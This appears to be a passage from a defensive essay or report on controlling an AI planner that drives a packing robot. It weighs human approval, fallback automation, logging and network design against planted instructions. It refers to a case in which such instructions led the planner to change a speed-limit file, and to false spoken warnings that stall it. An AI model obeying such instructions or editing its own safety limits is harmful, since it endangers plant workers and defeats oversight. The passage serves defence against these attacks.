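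A human in the loop at the packing bench could approve the robot's actions or changes to its configuration. Having the operator approve every movement would defeat the purpose of the robot, and the operator would soon approve requests without reading them. Having the safety engineer approve every change to a speed limit is much more practical because such changes are rare. This would prevent case 1, provided the planner has no other way to edit the file. A signed mission falls somewhere between these two options.

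CISA and its partners also recommend that every process that uses AI be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. The packing arm could keep a fixed program for its most common order, so that the plant can switch off the planner without stopping all work. The fixed program would also help against false spoken warnings, which can leave a planner waiting indefinitely.

Some of the advice on records is useful for investigating tampering by instruction. Plants should log the inputs and outputs of AI components and give the AI an identity distinct from those of users and other machines. In case 1, the log would then at least show that the change came from the planner, not the safety engineer.

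Network design is more difficult. The agencies prefer systems that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. This suits a model that predicts when a motor will fail, because a person can read the prediction and decide what to do. But a planner in the cloud has to send commands back to the robot many times an hour. A plant could run the planner on its own site or pass its commands through a narrow, checked interface, but either way it has to accept more incoming traffic than the agencies would like.

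The advice is a year old, and language models have become considerably more capable since. Better models, such as those that resisted most planted instructions in the LEASH experiments, somewhat weaken the agencies' argument about reliability. But a safety controller can enforce a speed limit without understanding any text, so there is little reason to give that decision to a planner.
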